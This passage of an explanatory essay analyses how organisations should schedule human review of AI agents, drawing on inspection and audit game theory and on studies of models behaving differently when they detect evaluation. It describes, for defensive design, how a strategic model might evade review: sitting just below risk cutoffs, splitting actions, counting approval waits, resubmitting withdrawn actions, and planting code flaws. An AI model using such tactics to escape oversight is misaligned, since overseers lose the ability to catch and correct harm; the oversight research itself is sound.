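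People were also less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. Among Anthropic's business customers and other developers who connect to its models directly, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This may be because approving each step is less practical in a long task. If so, convenience also affects where people review.

Trust based on an agent's record should also change when the model changes. The longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. The data also gives no indication that users went back to closer supervision when a new model arrived, but it covers only the longest 0.1% of turns and could miss such a change.

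The study therefore supports a mixture of earned trust and habit, but doesn't show how much of each. A better test would be whether the same users return to manual approval after a serious mistake or a new model release. Even trust based on experience may extend to irreversible actions, which users have rarely seen. Anthropic classified about 0.8% of actions as irreversible, so 1,000 harmless actions would typically include only eight irreversible ones. Eight harmless results are consistent with a harm rate of up to 31% for irreversible actions.

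### Why a clean start can mislead

The main objection to relaxing review after a good start is that the harm an organisation most fears may not have appeared yet. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the agents in the example will take about one harmful action in the first ten days and ten over all 100. Even with 500 random reviews a day, reviewers have a 61% chance of finding none by day 10. OpenAI also notes that people may need to watch a system for a long time to detect rare failures, and that changes in users, tasks and settings make comparisons harder.

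A clean record is even less reassuring if the model behaves differently when it expects scrutiny. According to OpenAI, more capable models are better at noticing the artificial details that give a test away, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Changes in behaviour may also become harder to detect. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports signs from pre-release testing that several properties people rely on to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

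A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap at 10 to 37 percentage points and reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

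A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it knew it was being tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted its results in opposite directions. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting planted instructions, perhaps because they mistook genuine warnings for an attack. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the exact gap is uncertain.

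In early review, an organisation therefore can't correct a clean record by assuming that it makes the model look better than it is. The direction of the error may differ between models, and developers don't always report that direction. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little idea of how the choices changed.

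Early deployment has an advantage over testing, because the work is real and contains fewer clues that it is a test. But an agent that has to wait for approval at every other step can still tell that people are watching closely. If it behaves well for ten days and then begins to cause harm, it would take about 18 harmful actions before reviewers catch one under the 500-a-day schedule, compared with ten under an even pace.

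### A permanent minimum and unannounced resets

Setting a fixed minimum level of review is part of the answer. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the American consumer group Public Citizen, warns that staged pilots can make human review "episodic rather than continuous". A permanent random sample, like the 10% in Doctronic's programme, keeps review continuous, though at a much lower rate than at the start.

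The organisation can use the 1/*p* rule to choose the minimum review rate for each kind of action. If it could bear an average of *n* harmful actions of one kind before someone catches the fault, it reviews at least 1/*n* of all actions of that kind.

| Kind of action | Actions a day | Harmful actions it could bear | Minimum share reviewed | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged and irreversible | 20 | 1 | 100% | 20 |
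| Reaching outside the workspace | 180 | 5 | 20% | 36 |
| Reversible edits | 800 | 40 | 2.5% | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 76 |

The minimum takes 7,600 of the 10,000 reviews, which leaves 2,400 for when they are most valuable. The organisation could use half of these in the first ten days, when it would review 196 actions a day, and keep the other 1,200 for resets. The 500-a-day schedule would not meet the minimum, because it leaves only 56 reviews a day later on, fewer than the required 76.

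Some of those resets should be unannounced, so that a model that behaves well during a known trial period can't rely on lighter review afterwards. Unannounced resets give no extra protection against ordinary faults. If a fault causes one harmful action a day, concentrating reviews on randomly chosen days leaves the average number of harmful actions unchanged. If it causes many a day, the average rises slightly, because the fault can do a lot of damage before the next day of heavy review.

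Unannounced resets also let the organisation check whether its early record still holds. Suppose reviewers found harm in 1% of actions during the first ten days. If they sample 1,200 later actions the same way, they should find about 12 harmful ones. Finding 36 would mean that the agent's work, the attacks against it or its behaviour under lighter review had changed. The organisation could then return to the early level of review while it looked for the cause.

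The comparison works only if the agent can't tell when a reset has begun. Reviewers should therefore read the extra actions in the records afterwards instead of making the agent wait for approval. Reviewing them afterwards can't prevent harm from those actions, but most of them will be edits that people can undo. Privileged actions can still wait for approval because they do so every day, so the delay doesn't reveal a reset.

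## Randomising reviews against a model that can predict them

Unannounced resets make it hard to predict when an organisation will review most heavily, but a strategic model may still be able to predict which actions people will review on an ordinary day. Suppose people check every action with a risk score of 70 or more, and the model can estimate how the monitor assigns scores. An action that scores 69 then has no chance of review, however much harm it does. The model might also split an action that would score 90 into several that score 60 each. An agent that waits for approval can learn from experience which actions need it, even if it never reads the rules.

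If the organisation chooses some of its reviews at random, the model can no longer predict with certainty that a given action will go unchecked. Deciding how often to review each kind of action is then a problem in game theory. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes inspection games as involving an inspector with limited resources and someone with an incentive to break the rules. Researchers have applied these games to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion.

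### What a harmful action is worth to the model

Suppose a harmful action in class *i* is worth *v*ᵢ to the model. People review actions in that class with probability *p*ᵢ and have a catch rate of *d*, so they catch the harmful action with probability *dp*ᵢ. If they do, the model gains nothing and also bears a cost *L*. Its expected gain is therefore

*v*ᵢ(1 − *dp*ᵢ) − *Ldp*ᵢ.

The model will choose the class with the largest expected gain, so the organisation should make that largest gain as small as possible. While one class offers more than the others, moving reviews to it from a less attractive class helps. This stops working once all the reviewed classes offer the same gain *g* and the unreviewed ones offer no more than *g*. Solving for the review probability gives

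*p*ᵢ = (*v*ᵢ − *g*) / (*d*(*v*ᵢ + *L*)).

### The running example with a strategic model

To begin with, assume that reviewers always recognise harm (*d* = 1), that the model loses nothing beyond the failed action when it is caught (*L* = 0), and that it gains as much from a harmful action as the organisation loses. The model's expected gain is then *v*(1 − *p*).

| How the organisation chooses 100 reviews | Privileged actions reviewed | Actions outside the workspace reviewed | Edits reviewed | Largest gain open to the model | Accidental harm prevented |
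|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal review | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90 | 10% |
| All privileged actions, then a predictable 80 outside the workspace | 100% | 80 of 180, known in advance | 0% | 20 | 37.5% |
| All privileged actions, then a random 80 outside the workspace | 100% | 44% | 0% | 11.1 | 37.5% |
| Best mix | 89% | 46% | 0% | 10.9 | 35.7% |

If the model can predict which 80 actions outside the workspace people will review, perhaps because reviewers always take the first ones of the day, it can use any of the other 100 and gain the full 20 units. If software picks the 80 at random, the model's expected gain falls to 11.1 units.

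That step accounts for about 97% of the possible improvement. It doesn't let more accidental harm through, because all 180 actions are equally valuable to review. The best mix moves about two more reviews a day from privileged actions to actions outside the workspace, which lowers the model's gain by only another 0.2 units and lets slightly more accidental harm through. Since most harmful actions are accidents, most organisations should keep reviewing every privileged action and randomise only the rest.

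Equal review is also random, but it leaves the model a gain of 90 because nine out of ten privileged actions go unchecked. Randomising is useful only after the organisation has decided which classes should get more review.

The best mix gives edits no reviews because a harmful edit is worth at most 5 units to the model. The organisation would need more than 154 reviews a day to make the other classes less attractive to the model than edits. If it keeps the ten random edit reviews it uses to measure harm, the model's largest gain rises from 10.9 to 12.0.

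Reviewers' mistakes change the result more than the choice of mix does. At a catch rate of 80%, a harmful privileged action has an expected gain of 20 units even if people review every privileged action, so randomising the other reviews can't bring the largest gain below 20. The largest gain falls to 13.6 if a second person independently checks a random 40% of privileged actions and the organisation uses its other 72 reviews on random actions outside the workspace.

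The organisation may also misjudge the model's goals. Suppose a harmful edit is worth 15 units to the model instead of 5, because its goal is to plant a flaw in the code. The best mix would then put 32 of the 100 reviews on edits, but each edit would still have only a 4% chance of review. The model's largest gain would fall from 15 to 14.4, while the share of accidental harm prevented would drop from 35.7% to 30%. Random human review is a poor defence for a class this large, so the organisation would do better to rely on a monitor or automated tests for edits.

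### Separate lotteries and random cutoffs

An organisation's software can apply these probabilities by running a separate lottery for each action, or by drawing a random cutoff score each day and sending people every action at or above it. With a random cutoff, higher-scoring actions are more likely to be reviewed because more of the possible cutoffs lie below them.

Both methods can produce the probabilities in the best mix. With a cutoff, people would review all privileged actions and all actions outside the workspace on 46% of days, only privileged actions on 43%, and no actions on 11%. The table compares the two methods when a model spreads harm over ten actions outside the workspace in one day.

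| | Separate lotteries | One cutoff a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews needed | 87 to 113 on 95% of days | 200, 20 or 0 |
| Chance that all ten harmful actions escape review | 0.2% | 54% |
| Chance that at least one escapes review | Almost 100% | 54% |

Lotteries fit a fixed budget much better than a cutoff that moves a lot from day to day. A team that can do 100 reviews a day can't save unused time from quiet days to do 200 on busy ones. If 100 is a strict limit, the organisation can set the lottery probabilities to average 87 reviews a day. It will then exceed the limit on only about 2% of days, and the model's largest gain rises from 10.9 to 12.3. A cutoff that moves only slightly would also fit the budget, but actions well below it would never get a review.

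Lotteries also do better when harm takes many steps or when people stop an agent after one catch. In both cases the model succeeds only if all ten actions escape review. The cutoff does better if one success is enough and a catch has no consequences, since it blocks all ten attempts on 46% of days. It loses that advantage if the first catch ends the run, because the first attempt has a 54% chance of escaping review under either method.

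A daily cutoff also makes reviews easier to predict. If an agent sends an ordinary message in the morning and doesn't have to wait, a strategic model can infer that similar messages will go through for the rest of the day. A separate lottery for each message prevents this, because whether one message is reviewed doesn't affect the chance that the next one is.

Lotteries fail, however, if the agent can try again. Suppose it can withdraw an action that the software has selected for review and submit a slightly different version. At a review probability of 46%, it has about a 90% chance of getting a version through without review in three attempts. The organisation should therefore review selected actions even after the agent withdraws them, and apply the result of the draw to later versions of the same action.

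### Reviews that an agent can count

To use exactly 80 reviews on 180 actions that arrive one at a time, software can review each action with probability

reviews left / actions left.

To choose 80 of 180 actions for review as they arrive, the software selects the first with probability 80/180. If it selects the first, it selects the second with probability 79/179, and otherwise with probability 80/179. Continuing this way makes every set of 80 actions equally likely to be reviewed, but the software needs a good forecast of how many actions will arrive.

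This rule also solves a version of a game devised by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The other player sees each inspection and chooses when to commit a violation. Von Stengel shows that the rule is optimal if getting caught ends the game but carries no further penalty. The calculation assumes that an inspection always detects a violation in the same period.

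If there is a penalty, the inspector should save more inspections for later. With one inspection, three periods and a penalty as large as the gain from a successful violation, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 25%, in the second with 25% and in the third with 50%. Otherwise the other player could wait for the inspector to use up the inspection and then break the rules safely.

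That temptation remains even when the inspector uses the best strategy. In a version where the inspector commits to a random schedule in advance, von Stengel finds that the other player obeys the rules while any inspections remain, then breaks them as often as it can. An agent that has to wait for approval could likewise count its waits to track how many reviews are left. If it knows that the team does 100 reviews a day, it can tell that every action after the hundredth review will go through unreviewed.

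When several agents work side by side, each has more trouble counting reviews because it sees only its own waits. The organisation can also keep a few reviews for the end of the day, or decide whether to review each action by an independent lottery and accept that the number of reviews will vary. For actions that people can undo, reviewers can read the records afterwards, so the agent has no waits to count.

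### Public probabilities and secret draws

None of these calculations requires the review probabilities to be secret. The best mix limits the model's gain to 10.9 even if the model can predict those probabilities exactly, as long as it cannot predict the result of the next draw.

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, compare publishing the review probabilities to cryptography, where a method should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. They warn against "security through obscurity", meaning protection that depends on nobody discovering the rules. A secret review policy is especially fragile with AI agents, which may be able to read the internal documents that describe it. Publishing the probabilities also lets outsiders check that the organisation reviews as much as it promised.

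To keep the draws secret, the software should make each one only after the agent has submitted the action, and the agent should have no access to the program or its random numbers. Reviewers shouldn't choose which actions to review, because people tend to follow patterns that a model could learn.

The organisation also has to stick to the published probabilities when reviewers find no harm. If review deters all harm, there will be none to find, and managers may start to skip reviews. Von Stengel points out that an inspector who isn't bound by a commitment would stop inspecting someone who always obeys. He describes using a "roulette wheel" to decide whether to inspect, with a probability that others can verify. For AI review, a log of the draws would let auditors check the probabilities later.

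### Audit games in hospitals and welfare offices

*Audit Games* models a hospital whose employees may look at patient records without a good reason. The hospital commits to a probability of checking each record access, and an employee who knows these probabilities chooses the most rewarding violation. Blocki and colleagues show that the hospital's best policy has the same structure as the best mix in the running example. Apart from special cases, the hospital either never checks an access or checks it just often enough to make it as attractive as the employee's best choice.

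The hospital also decides how severely to punish violations. Harsh penalties count against the hospital in this model because they create a fearful workplace. For AI agents, the comparable harm would be the useful work lost if people shut an agent down after every suspicious action. The model assumes that the hospital can check only one access, that the employee commits one violation, and that the hospital knows what each violation is worth to the employee.

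*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) allows for several inspectors who can each check only certain things, such as managers who audit only their own staff. It shows how to turn a set of review probabilities into assignments without overloading any inspector. Suppose only one reviewer in the running example understands permission changes, and that reviewer can check 15 a day. At least a quarter of the 20 privileged actions then go unreviewed, so the model's largest gain is 25 units, no matter how many other reviewers the organisation hires.

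Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, tested random auditing on data from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. On a working day, its staff opened patient records about 1.8 million times, which set off more than 30,000 alerts. The researchers defined seven kinds of alert, such as an employee opening the record of someone with the same surname or address. They then simulated employees who knew the audit policy and chose which records to open.

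The proposed policy drew the order of the alert types at random from an optimised set and limited the time spent on each type. It did much better than three simpler policies:

- Checking the most serious alerts first did very poorly, because the simulated employees could predict which alerts the auditor would never reach.
- Putting the alert types in a completely random order also left much larger losses than the optimised policy, even with well-chosen time limits.
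- Choosing the time limits at random, then finding the best order for them, was usually the best of the three but still clearly worse than the optimised policy.

When there was enough time to check about a fifth of the alerts, the optimised policy deterred every simulated employee. A second test on 1,000 credit applications gave similar results.

The fixed order failed, which supports the case against predictable review. It is less certain that the optimised policy would work as well in other settings, because the researchers set the rewards and penalties by hand, gave the auditor full knowledge of them, and treated every employee as a perfectly rational potential violator. In the running example, a simple random draw does almost as well as the best mix, but the hospital results show that this won't be true everywhere.

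In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), the "agents" are people who may make false claims to get welfare payments or loans. An audit always exposes a false claim, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. The best policies again make all the false claims still worth considering about equally attractive. If the audit budget is too small, everybody claims the highest payment, and the agency should use all its audits on those claims. The running example has a similar threshold, since the first 16 reviews a day should all go to privileged actions.

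Das and colleagues also show why an organisation that hopes to deter violations should review slightly more than the exact minimum. In one of their examples, an honest claim is worth 1 to the claimant, a false claim is worth 2 and the penalty for lying is 4. At an audit rate of 25%, lying and honesty are worth the same on average, so everyone might still lie, but just above that rate everyone is honest. A tiny increase in auditing therefore raises the agency's worst-case result from 0.25 to almost 1.9.

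All these methods require an estimate of what a violation is worth to the person or model committing it. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2018) studies what an auditor can do without that estimate. The auditor adjusts to past results and tries to do nearly as well, over many rounds, as the best policy it could have chosen with hindsight.

How well this works depends on the opponent's memory. Blocki and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee such a result against an opponent who adapts to the entire history. Better results are possible against a series of temporary employees who each start afresh, although the calculations can still be impractical. An agent that remembers nothing from earlier tasks resembles a temporary employee, while one that keeps notes between tasks, or shares them with other agents, is closer to the adaptive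 opponent.

### When announced reviews deter more

Economists have found cases where random enforcement is the wrong choice. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) considers a city with too few police to watch every road. If drivers don't know where the police are, the chance of a fine may be so low that they speed everywhere. If the city announces the locations, drivers at least slow down on those roads. Secrecy is better only when there are enough police, or the fine is high enough, to deter speeding everywhere.

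The same calculation applies to the 180 actions outside the workspace and their 80 reviews. If the model loses at least 25 units when caught, random review deters harm in all 180. If it loses only 10, each harmful action still has an expected gain of 6.7 units under random review, so the model would cause harm in all 180. If the organisation announces which 80 it will review, the model causes harm only in the other 100.

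The benefit of announcing reviews depends on whether people review actions before or after they take effect. If people can only review irreversible actions afterwards, they can't undo the harm, just as a police officer who stops a speeding driver can't undo the danger already caused. In that case, 180 harmful actions take effect under random review and 100 under announced review. If people review actions beforehand, they stop 80 of the 180 attempts under random review, so 100 succeed under either policy.

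Random review then catches 80 harmful actions, any one of which could lead the organisation to withdraw the model, while announced review catches none. Random review is also safer if the model plans only one harmful action, because that action would have a 44% chance of being reviewed. If reviews were announced, the model would pick an action that nobody would check. Lazear finds a similar conflict in taxation, where announcing audits can deter more fraud but secret audits bring in more money.

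*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) makes a related argument for concentrating enforcement on an arbitrary group. Suppose 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain to be caught, so all 50 potential criminals commit crimes. If they announce that they will check all 50 people with brown eyes, only the potential criminals with blue eyes, about 25 people, commit crimes.

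This result depends on how people respond to the risk of being checked. If each increase in police checks deters fewer people than the one before, checking everyone at the same rate is better. Concentrating checks helps when a moderate risk deters few people and a high risk deters many. Eeckhout and colleagues show that the police never need more than two levels of enforcement.

The argument also assumes that offenders can't easily move from the heavily checked group to the other one. That holds for groups defined by eye colour, but an agent that can both send messages and edit files can easily switch between them. Concentrated review makes more sense for separate agents with separate permissions. If a billing agent can't touch code, heavy review of billing won't cause it to plant a flaw in the code. But if the billing and coding agents run on the same model and pursue the same goal, the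 harm could move from one to the other.

Some organisations combine announcements with randomness. According to Eeckhout and colleagues, police in the Belgian province of East Flanders announced which stretch of motorway they would monitor during a six-hour period, but not exactly where the radar would be, in which direction or for how long. An organisation could likewise announce that people will review half of all permission changes this week, without revealing which half.

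### Whether review can deter a model

In the first version of the running example, when a reviewer caught a harmful action, the action failed but the model faced no other penalty. Random review therefore couldn't deter the model, since any chance of success was better than none. Assuming reviewers recognise every harmful action they review, the next table shows how many daily reviews would remove all expected gain from harmful actions in every class.

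| Cost of a catch to the model | Reviews a day needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 405 |
| 25 | 229 |
| 75 | 99 |
| 500 | 18 |

If the model lost 75 units when caught, the organisation's existing budget would be just enough. At a catch rate of 80%, the organisation would need 124 reviews. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured, even reviewing every privileged action would deter the model only if it lost at least 635 units when caught.

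An AI system's loss from being caught is hard to estimate. A person caught breaking the rules can lose money, a job or their freedom. A model has no salary, and stopping its current task may matter little if the task was nearly finished. Being caught could matter much more if the model has a long-term goal, because people might revoke its permissions or replace it, and it would lose any later progress toward that goal.

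But a model with such a goal may also be willing to wait for a bigger opportunity. If the model loses 75 units when caught, a 57% chance of detection is enough to deter a harmful action that would gain it 100 units if undetected. For an action that would gain it 100,000 units, the chance would have to be above 99.9%. Deterrence is therefore weakest against the most harmful actions, and organisations should rely on blocking these actions instead of making them unattractive.

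Deterrence also requires the model to work out how the review policy affects it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models do this by having them choose from a menu of truthful and misleading reports under two audit rules. One rule made the audit depend on what the model reported, so the model could gain by leaving things out. Honesty was the best strategy under the other rule, where the audit was independent of the report.

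When the researchers listed the expected payoff of each choice, the models almost always picked the most profitable one, whether or not it was honest. When the researchers described only the rule, the models chose the truthful report much less often, even when it was the best choice. This suggests that a published review policy would deter current models less than the calculations imply, but also that these models are worse at exploiting a policy than a perfectly rational opponent would be, which makes predictable review less worrying for now. The researchers varied the audit rule but not the stated chance of an audit, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would behave differently at a review probability of 50% than at 10%.

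The same paper calculates that if 10% of the auditing didn't depend on the report, honesty would be the best choice for a perfectly rational reporter in 98.4% of the simulated cases. That is a good reason to keep some reviews independent of anything the agent writes about its own actions, since an agent could otherwise avoid review by describing a risky action as routine.

Random review still detects harm if deterrence fails completely. If a model keeps causing harm through actions outside the workspace, people using the best mix catch it after 2.2 harmful actions on average, counting the one they catch. If they always review the same predictable 80 actions and the model uses the other 100, they never catch it. They also never catch harmful edits if nobody reviews edits. The permanent minimum of 20 random edits a day would let people catch that harm eventually, but it would raise the model's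 largest gain from 10.9 to 13.0.
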